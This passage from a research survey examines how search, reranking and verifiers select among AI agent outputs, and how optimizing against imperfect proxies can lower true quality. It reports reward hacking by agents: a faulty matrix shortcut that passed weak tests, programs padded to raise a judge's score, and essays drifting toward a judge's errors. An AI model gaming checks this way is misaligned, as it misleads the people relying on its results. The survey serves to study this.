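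The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations put the probability of an ordinary edit at 40%, 50% and 60%, the imitator uses 40%. If they put the probability of deleting a test at 0%, 1% and 2%, it uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

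If the correct explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the demonstrator. Search also could not introduce an action that the demonstrator never takes, however many candidates the scaffold drew, because the imitator gives that action zero probability and selection can only multiply that probability.

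The underlying theory comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It shows that, with high probability, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the imitator in control. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, since the cubes of the probabilities that it asks have a finite sum.

This imitator is only a mathematical construction. An exact version would need an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation to test. They suggest that several separately trained models might serve as the set of explanations, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because every model could miss the same explanation.

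## Experiments on whether search makes agents more successful

The mathematical limits describe the most that selection could change an agent's behaviour. Most experiments with working agents measure only how much more often an agent completes its task when it searches.

The gain in success rate gives a minimum for the amount of selection, but no maximum. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time without search and 40% with it, successful trajectories have become twice as likely, so the largest density ratio is at least 2. But suppose a verifier always picks the longest of five patches, and length is unrelated to whether a patch works. The success rate stays the same, while the longest patches become up to five times as likely. A method that adds little success may therefore select very little, or it may select strongly for something unrelated to success.

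### Tree search on web tasks in 2024

Koh and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison, mainly on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on working copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. A typical task is to find the cheapest red Toyota below a given price, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Its best-first search used the settings given earlier, with a depth and branching factor of 5 and a budget of 20 states.

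Search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%. Allowing more actions helped much less. A GPT-4o agent without search scored 19.8% when it could take 30 actions, while the searching agent could commit to only five. Search raised the success rate of a weaker model, Llama-3-70B, from 7.6% to 16.7%. On WebArena, an older set of 812 tasks that don't require understanding images, search raised GPT-4o's rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. People complete 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks and 78% of those in WebArena.

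The largest relative gain came on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. In one shopping task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it tried several ways to continue, backed out of the bad ones and found the second item.

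#### Reranking against tree search

Koh and colleagues also compared several versions of the GPT-4o agent on 200 of the tasks. The agent completed 24.5% of these without search, so they were somewhat easier than the full set.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Reranking of whole attempts, at about seven attempts | 30% |
| Tree search, up to 5 states per search | 32.0% |
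| Tree search, up to 20 states per search | 37.0% |
| Tree search guided by the benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Reranking levelled off at around seven attempts. Five attempts used about as much computing as tree search with a budget of five states, so with roughly equal computing tree search was probably ahead by a few points, though two points on this subset is only four tasks. The clearer advantage of tree search is that it kept improving with a larger budget after reranking had stopped.

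That improvement came with a much looser limit on how far selection could move the agent's behaviour. The density ratio can be at most 7 when reranking seven attempts. The tree search drew 20 outputs at each state, so the limit for a five-action path is roughly 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The true ratio was certainly far lower for most trajectories, but a developer who switched from reranking to tree search for the extra seven points would still lose most of the guarantee.

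The quality of the value function mattered about as much as the size of the tree. When it used one GPT-4o judgement per state instead of the average of 20, success fell from 37.0% to 28.5%, below the result for reranking. Using the benchmark's own check as the value function raised success to 43.5%. That check always recognises when a task is complete but gives no credit for partial progress, so a value function that also measured progress perfectly might do better.

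#### Where these benchmarks stand now

Newer models have beaten all of these scores, often without tree search. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a table called *Web navigation on VisualWebArena All Shopping Classifieds Reddit*. It lists an agent from July 2025 that scored 45% with no verifier. An ordinary verifier raised its score to 46%, and an improved one raised it to 54%, using 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The same table lists a 2024 agent that used Monte Carlo tree search and scored 34% with 9.3 times as many tokens. This is weak evidence against tree search, because the two agents come from different years and probably used different models.

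By May 2026, the highest score in Wizwand's *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910* was 58.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 38.4% when given screenshots with labelled page elements, a setup similar to GPT-4o's. *WebChallenger* (2026) lists an agent built on an open model at 46.6%. On WebArena, the vendor Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a 2026 system at 71.6%, not far below the human rate. Koh and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that search helped a weak agent, but they don't show how much it would help a current one.

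The benchmark also has faults that affect every score on it. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), its tasks come from templates, and no automated check confirms that each one is possible or non-trivial. Variations on a task swap only details within the same pages.

Results are less encouraging for planning without selection. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an agent that wrote its full plan before acting completed 36.29% of WebArena tasks, against 38.41% for an agent that decided step by step. The planning agent was a proof of concept that hadn't been tuned for performance, and it did better than the step-by-step agent on two of the five kinds of site. The comparison suggests that writing a plan doesn't automatically help when the scaffold doesn't choose among several plans.

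### When a good attempt exists but the scaffold picks another

Reranking fails when none of the attempts succeeds, or when at least one does but the verifier selects a failed one. The oracle rate, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, separates these two cases. Papers often call it pass@K, for K attempts. The oracle rate minus the success rate of the selected attempts is the share of tasks on which the verifier selected a failed attempt although a successful one was available.

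Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of 100 bugs, and a verifier selects one attempt per bug. A single attempt per bug fixes 50 bugs on average, at least one of the four attempts succeeds on 70, and the selected attempts fix 60. Of the 40 remaining failures, 30 are bugs the agent never fixed, and 10 are bugs where the verifier chose a failed attempt over a successful one. Selection therefore achieves half of the 20-point gain that a perfect verifier would produce.

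#### Ten general-purpose agents

Li and colleagues measured this gap on 496 tasks in web search, programming, reasoning and tool use. Every agent had the tools for all the tasks at once, so it had to work out which ones it needed. In this setting, the ten models completed about 35% of tasks on average.

Going from one attempt to four raised the oracle rate, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, by roughly half. A rise of that size would take a rate of 35% to about 53%. If every task had the same 35% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would include a success on 82% of tasks. Attempts at the same task evidently tend to succeed or fail together, and extra attempts help mainly on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

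The success rate of the selected attempts was consistently below the oracle rate, whether the scaffold used majority voting or had the model compare attempts in pairs. It sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, but it generally did worse than the models judging their own work. They suggest that a model can more easily assess its own way of solving a problem.

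Leniency may also explain part of self-judgement's advantage. The self-judgement score counts only the attempts that were correct, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. The pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, because they end with one chosen attempt that is either right or wrong.

#### Verifiers built for the purpose

Two studies from mid-2026 put more work into the verifier and got larger or more consistent gains. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. The model first splits the question into requirements it can check separately. For each candidate answer, it looks for evidence and labels each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. The scaffold returns the answer with the largest share of supported requirements.

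In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the recorded runs in pairs. For Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, they took five attempts per task from GPT-5.5 and used an older, smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the verifier. For SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, they took one attempt from each of three models.

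The table gives the results of both studies. The last column is the fraction of the possible gain that selection achieved. For the web-search agents, the oracle rate comes from dividing the success rate by the share of solvable questions on which the method picked a correct answer.

| Test | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Oracle rate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
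| Four search benchmarks, GPT-5-mini | 4 | 59.2% | 67.4% | about 74% | 54% |
| Four search benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 71.3% | 76.9% | about 82% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Kwok and colleagues say they captured a large portion of the available improvement, which seems generous for a quarter and three-eighths. The Terminal-Bench figures match 74, 77 and 82 tasks out of 89, so the verifier gained three tasks and missed five. On SWE-bench Verified, selection scored only 1.4 points higher than the best of the three models, which scored 76.8% by itself. In a simulated medical records system, selecting among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%.

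Zhao and colleagues report another measure, selection accuracy. It is the share of questions answered correctly among those for which at least one candidate was correct:

$$\text{selection accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions where the selected answer is correct}}{\text{questions where any candidate is correct}}$$

Their method scores 90.7% with GPT-5-mini and 94.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. These scores are high partly because every candidate is correct on many of the questions, so any verifier would choose correctly. Picking one of GPT-5-mini's four answers at random would score about 80% on the same measure. For Kwok and colleagues' Terminal-Bench attempts, a random pick would score about 90%, and their verifier scores 94%.

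#### More attempts

Zhao and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 1 to 16 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about obscure facts. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with four and 70.0% with 16. Accuracy with majority voting barely changed, because a plausible wrong answer was often more common than the correct one. Choosing the answer in which the model reported the most confidence improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off.

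These results probably differ from Li and colleagues' because of the tasks and the verifier. A short answer to a question with several explicit conditions is easy to check one condition at a time, and the verifier could look up new evidence. Judges that only compare two long trajectories have much less evidence to use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested short, single answers, so reports, tables and other open-ended work may be harder.

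Zhao and colleagues used the method's own checks to help find errors in 10 of the 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and revised these questions before computing the main results. Corrections found this way could slightly favour the method. But the confirmed errors included questions with several valid answers, so leaving them in would also have been misleading. They also tested a separate, unrevised set.

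The oracle rate becomes harder to interpret as the number of attempts grows. Kwok and colleagues found that for 98.9% of Terminal-Bench V2 tasks, at least one run on the entire leaderboard passed. With that many runs, some may have passed by luck or by exploiting a weak test, as the rare cheating patch does for the booking bug. A verifier that rejected such a run would appear to have made an error.

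### How narrowly verifiers separate good runs from bad

Many language model judges lose information by grading runs in whole numbers, so two quite different runs often get the same grade. Kwok and colleagues found ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In one run, the agent checked its faster query against the original on the real database. In another run, which failed, it checked only on a database it had made itself. A judge with a five-point scale compared the two runs 100 times and gave them the same grade 88 times.

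Their solution averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a probability of 60% to a grade of 4 and 40% to a grade of 5, the score is 4.4 instead of 4. This method removed the ties but turned some of them into mistakes. With a 20-point scale, it ranked the better database run higher in 77 of the 100 repetitions and the worse one higher in the other 23.

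Across many pairs of one successful and one failed run, the verifier preferred the successful run 74.7% of the time with a single judgement, 77.5% with the average of 16 judgements, and 78.3% when the judgement was split into three criteria. Averaging reduces random variation but can't correct an error that the model makes every time. The remaining errors matter more as the number of runs (n) grows, because the scaffold compares each good run with more bad ones that might outscore it.

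Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, measured how far apart the scores were. They applied Kwok and colleagues' method to a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks and five recorded runs for each, using a different model as the verifier. On 36 tasks, some runs had passed and others had failed. Of the 180 scores for runs on these tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the highest and second-highest scores on a task was 0.049, and for 14 tasks the gap was less than 0.02.

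Part of this crowding may come from the arithmetic. Kwok and colleagues convert the scores R of two runs into a preference for the first:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Each R lies between 0 and 1, so P is only 0.73 even when one run scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the scores that Sun and colleagues plotted are averages of these preferences, they must all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The top two runs may also both have passed, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily separate a good run from a bad one. The top-scoring run failed on 12 of the 36 tasks, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

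Best-of-n ignores the size of these gaps. It returns the top-scoring run whether that run wins by 0.001 or by 0.5, and the limit on the density ratio is the same. When the gaps are small, what the scaffold selects for depends on what causes them. If they are random, the result is close to an ordinary draw from the base policy, and search wastes computing but changes little. If the verifier consistently favours confident summaries, for example, selection makes them more common without making the agent more successful. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such verifiers are sensitive to presentation, to the order of the candidates and to whether a model is judging its own output.

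#### Checking the work itself

Sun and colleagues' alternative examines what each run produced. Language models in several roles list the task's requirements, devise checks, run them in a copy of the finished environment and review the evidence. The model that writes the final requirements never sees the agent's own account, so the agent can't redefine the task as something easier. A fixed program then assigns one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted".

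This verifier succeeded on 30 of the 36 mixed tasks, while Kwok and colleagues' method succeeded on 24 with the same model. Across all 89 tasks, the verifier succeeded on 80 and their method on 74. An oracle that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have succeeded on 86. Kwok and colleagues' best published configuration, which used another model, reached about 78.

The six-task advantage is probably an overestimate. Sun and colleagues count a task as a success if a passing run is among the top-ranked candidates, even when a failing run ties with it. Ties are far more likely with so few verdicts than with a continuous score. A real scaffold has to return one run, and breaking ties at random would lose some of these tasks. A mixed set of five runs contains between one and four that pass, so picking a run at random would succeed between 20% and 80% of the time.

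The method failed on six tasks. On two, the verifier approved a failing run after comparing it with data that the agent had produced. On another two, it rejected the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. One of these tasks named three permitted code libraries, and the verifier objected to a standard module that wasn't on the list. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. A stronger verifier model corrected some errors on other runs but repeated the comparison with the agent's own data and the overly literal reading.

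### Feedback during a run

A verifier can also report faults while the agent is still working. Sun and colleagues compared the same agent with and without such feedback.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (triggering known software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

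On one FrontierMath problem, both versions of the agent first reached the same wrong answer. It differed from the correct answer by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted the answer using algebra, and the version with feedback then corrected it.

These are large gains, but each version ran only once per task. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with feedback and 6 only without it. If feedback made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Feedback also made the runs roughly ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues didn't compare these runs with an agent that used the same amount of computing in another way, such as making ten attempts.

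The gain also can't be attributed to selection alone, because the refutations change the model's context, as notes do in retries with feedback. A ten-task gain from this method and a three-task gain from reranking five attempts may correspond to very different distances from the base policy.

Li and colleagues tested sequential scaling, in which an agent does more work on a single attempt. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. For one model on search tasks, the last statistically clear improvement came at about 112,000 tokens. As the length increased, agents switched between success and failure on individual tasks, partly because each run started afresh and partly because long histories seemed to disrupt answers that had been correct. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, especially in programming, but they still levelled off or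 fell.

### A full score for a faulty program

One run that Sun and colleagues examined shows how much a success rate can leave out. The task was to write a function that finds a small matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library does. The matrix times the eigenvector had to equal the eigenvalue times the eigenvector, within a small tolerance.

The agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that subtracts one number from another. When the entries of the matrix differ greatly in size, these two numbers round to the same value, the difference becomes zero and the function returns a wrong vector. The program still got full marks on the benchmark. The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same single random matrix for each size, and its speed test discarded the answers without checking them. Sun and colleagues' verifier found a matrix on which the program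 failed and the standard library succeeded.

They describe this as reward hacking, meaning the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. That may be too strong. The agent left the shortcut in after its own stress test had revealed a failure of this kind, but a hurried programmer might also ignore an error that appears only with such extreme numbers. In either case, a verifier that rejects the program judges its quality more accurately than the benchmark does, yet could score worse for doing so in a test of selection. The gain on SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, as METR's review of test-passing patches showed.

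Benchmarks also leave out most side effects. Koh and colleagues ran their search on copies of websites that the scaffold could reset, so their agent achieved its 37.0% success rate in a setting where its discarded mistakes had no lasting consequences.

A success rate also doesn't measure how typical the chosen run was of the base policy. Suppose five attempts at the booking bug all pass, but four correct the comparison operator and the fifth replaces the project's whole date library. A scaffold gets the same score whether it returns one of the ordinary repairs or the replacement library. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to read the trajectories or estimate how often the base policy would produce them.

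## Experiments on when more selection makes results worse

To detect over-optimization, researchers have to increase selection while measuring true quality separately from the proxy score. Human judgements are the obvious measure, but they are expensive and plotting a curve requires many of them, so most of these experiments use a substitute, such as a larger reward model or a longer list of tests.

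### A large reward model in place of people

Later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is a language model retrained to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of many pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n with each proxy and measured the gold score of the chosen response.

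As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the change in the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, which corresponds to a divergence of about 10 nats.

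The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, n, so quality declines slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at 100 samples, a scaffold that drew 10,000 would still keep about three-quarters of the peak gain. It would take about 5 million samples to lose the entire gain.

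Random errors in the proxy would not normally produce such a decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so selection still improves quality, though inefficiently. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a consistent way about the responses it scores highest. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

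When Gao and colleagues replaced a policy of 1.2 billion weights with one of 6 billion, optimization helped less, since the responses were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold score took far more KL divergence to peak, and also to decline, than with best-of-n. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. A developer therefore can't use a peak measured for best-of-n to work out how many nats of stepwise selection an agent can undergo before its results get worse.

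Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, including those for best-of-n. The pattern therefore also held with different models. In both studies, however, true quality is measured by a gold reward model, which can make mistakes too. Any mistake it shares with its proxies counts as true quality, so real over-optimization could begin earlier than the curves suggest.

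### Finding the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define the rise and fall in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Let θ be the setting that controls selection, such as the number of samples, and suppose raising θ raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a value θ†, the hacking threshold, beyond which the average true reward is lower than at θ†.

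A made-up example shows how sharp the fall can be. Suppose a response's proxy rank u runs from 0 to 1, and its true quality is u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then follows rank almost exactly for most responses. It is 0.94 at rank 0.95, but drops to 0.62 at rank 0.99 and to zero at the very top. The average quality under best-of-n is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$$

The result is 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.82 with 10 samples, returns to 0.49 with 100, and falls to 0.09 with 1,000. Selecting the best of 1,000 therefore gives far worse results than not selecting, even though the proxy is accurate for about 95% of responses.

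#### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about the shape of this curve for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Under the theorem, as selection increases, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, which is too strong because the theorem allows true reward to rise throughout for some proxies.

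The theorem is also too broad as stated. Under it, average true reward has at most one turning point as selection increases, for any true reward that is bounded and non-negative. But suppose true quality is u − u¹⁰ + 0.9u¹⁰⁰, where u is the proxy rank scaled from 0 to 1, so responses just below the top are poor and those at the very top are excellent. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.42 with one sample to 0.55 with four, falls to 0.43 with 30, and then climbs to 0.83 with 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher quality. Guaranteeing at most one turning point requires a further condition, such as quality changing direction only once as the proxy rank rises.

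#### HedgeTune

To find the threshold, including for best-of-n, HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores.

```
collect responses with both a proxy score and a true score
replace each proxy score with its rank u, between 0 and 1
for a trial value of n:
    weight each true score by (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹
    add up the weighted scores
search for the n at which the total is zero, and round it
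```

The total is the rate at which average true quality changes with n. Increasing n makes responses above a certain rank more likely and those below it less likely. At n = 10, that rank is about 0.905. When the total is zero, the gain from the higher-ranked responses offsets the loss from the lower-ranked ones. For the example with quality u − u¹⁰⁰, this happens at n = 10.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws a fixed number of samples and picks one at random, with an adjustable preference for higher scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the highest-scoring one.

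Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true score equal to the proxy score except among the top-ranked responses, where they made the true score fall as the proxy score rose. Even when these were only 5% of all responses, soft best-of-n with the tuned setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

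They then used trained reward models, as Gao and colleagues had. A small language model generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scores from an established reward model served as the true reward. The proxy reward models had only 44 million weights and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong in some runs. Where true reward rose and then fell as selection increased, they found a setting at or near the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

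The main practical obstacle is the need for true scores, as Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest calibrating once with a stronger but slower judge, whose scores would then be treated as true, including any errors. Calibration also depends on the top of the ranking, where there is little data. In a set of 1,000 scored responses, only about ten are in the top 1%, where most of the damage in the example occurs.

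HedgeTune also optimizes an average, so a disaster too rare to appear in the calibration set has no effect on its choice of n.

### Pass/fail tests that accept wrong answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that false positives (wrong attempts that pass the check) limit the accuracy of a retry loop, however long it runs.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's attempts are correct and all of these pass, while 5% of its wrong attempts also pass. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

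$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.049}{0.069} \approx 71\%$$

More retries make the loop more likely to return an answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right. On 100 such tasks, ten attempts per task would return about 15 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and 50 attempts would return about 28 right and 69 wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about 1 in 440 wrong attempts.

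The loop still improves on a single unchecked attempt, since 29% of the attempts it accepts are right, compared with 2% of unchecked attempts. It does harm when it returns a wrong answer where the agent would otherwise have returned nothing. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a right one does good, the patches this loop accepts do more harm than good on average.

#### Why later attempts are worse

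Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much longer set of tests to judge true correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the longer set. As a result, many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

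They also found that false positives became more common in later attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This is because easy tasks pass early and leave the loop, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, which the model usually gets wrong.

Their simple model of this has two kinds of task, easy and hard. With figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply the following rates for each attempt the loop reaches.

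| Attempt | Task is easy | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to hurt than help. If the harm is twice the benefit, the loop should stop after one attempt. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the best choice is not to use the model.

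Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one. But for some models, the false-positive rate rose much more slowly, which allowed many more attempts when the penalty was low. They couldn't explain this difference.

False positives were also worse code in other ways, more often ignoring instructions about naming, line length and comments. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. These errors look like carelessness, but they would survive selection as easily as deliberate cheating.

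The tasks are very easy by current standards, so the measured rates are weak evidence about modern agents. The formula for accepted answers still applies to any verifier with false positives, if the attempts are independent.

#### Do stronger models fool tests more?

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the results above, which concern a different rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A stronger model can have a lower share because it makes far fewer errors, even if more of them pass. Suppose all correct answers pass. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass, about 5% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 31% of its accepted answers are wrong.

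*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. If each judge has a 60% chance of missing a particular flaw, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%. Voting reduces errors only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong about the answer being judged. The paper recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model it checks changes.

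### Search that trusts a weak judge

Tree search relies on a verifier at many points in a run, so the verifier's errors have more chances to affect the outcome. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with reranking and with iterative correction, in which the model repeatedly revises its best attempt. The tasks were writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems with short programs. The paper calls the verifier a discriminator and defines its accuracy as how often it scores a correct program above a wrong one.

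They first simulated discriminators of different accuracy by reversing a true score at random. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the discriminator was accurate 80% of the time or less, and improved sharply at 90%. They then used language models as discriminators. The table gives the results on Spider, a set of database questions. Without search, the model answered 62.3% of these correctly in one attempt.

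| Discriminator | Its accuracy | Reranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| The same model, trained to judge queries | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| Trained, and given the results of running each query | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect discriminator | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

With the two weaker discriminators, every form of search did worse than no search. Iterative correction and tree search could gain the most from a perfect discriminator, because they can produce attempts that aren't among the original five samples. They also lost more than reranking when the discriminator was poor.

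Chen and colleagues examined 37 Spider questions that reranking answered correctly but iterative correction got wrong when both used the best real discriminator. The discriminator caused 29 of these failures. In 15 of the 29, the agent had already found the right query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

The mathematics tests gave a clearer case of a score rising as the work got worse. Iterative correction reduced CodeLlama-13B's accuracy from 39.4% to 10.2% when the model judged its own programs. When asked for a corrected program, the model copied the old one and added an explanation in English. The explanation repeated words from the problem, which raised the score, but the result no longer ran. Rejecting programs that didn't run brought accuracy up to 42.2%.

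These results don't establish 90% as a general requirement, because they come from one small generator and most differences between the methods with real discriminators weren't statistically significant. But they fit the web tests by Koh and colleagues, where tree search also needed a good value function to beat reranking.

### Revising for a judge

Scores can diverge from quality even when no program chooses among attempts. In self-refinement, one model writes a draft, another comments on it and scores it, and the first revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this with essays and compared the second model's scores with human scores.

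The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge under different instructions, and each essay was revised five times. Three people also scored each version, using the same marking guide as the judge, with scores from 1 to 10. None of them saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. The judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell.

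The shared conversation seems to matter more than the shared weights, although Pan and colleagues suspect that author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. When another copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the essay's history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, which suggests that using the same model isn't enough to make them share mistakes. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was large only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw more history than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues didn't test an author and judge from different models.

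The effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose scores from human raters rose in the later revisions. This is modest evidence that more capable models are less prone to the effect, because the experiment used only 23 starting essays and two models.

The density-ratio limits for best-of-n don't cover retries with feedback, so they don't apply to this drift. An agent that retries with a judge's feedback could revise towards the judge's errors and then keep the version the judge rated highest, which would combine this drift with selection.

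### When the model's own confidence is the score

Some methods use no separate verifier and keep the response with the highest confidence score. This score measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few next tokens, averaged over the response, and takes almost no computation. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that selecting by this score often fails on hard problems.

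On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, correct answers from the model GPT-OSS-120B had higher confidence on average than wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had higher average confidence (9.03) than correct ones (8.79). Some of the wrong answers also had extremely high confidence, and picking the most confident of many responses tends to select these.

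With 64 samples, this kind of selection lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76.5% to 68.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the same model's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, much as the gold score did in the reward-model experiments. GPT-OSS-120B lost only about one point on LiveCodeBench, and a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained seven, so Kong and colleagues overstate the failure when they call it catastrophic.

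They attribute the failure to responses that commit to one approach too early, and get better results from a score that favours low confidence at the start and high confidence at the end. A score that works on average can still mislead on hard problems, where developers are most likely to want extra samples.

### Whole agent runs

Most of these experiments select among single responses or short programs. Fewer appear to increase selection over whole agent runs while tracking true quality, and those have mixed results.

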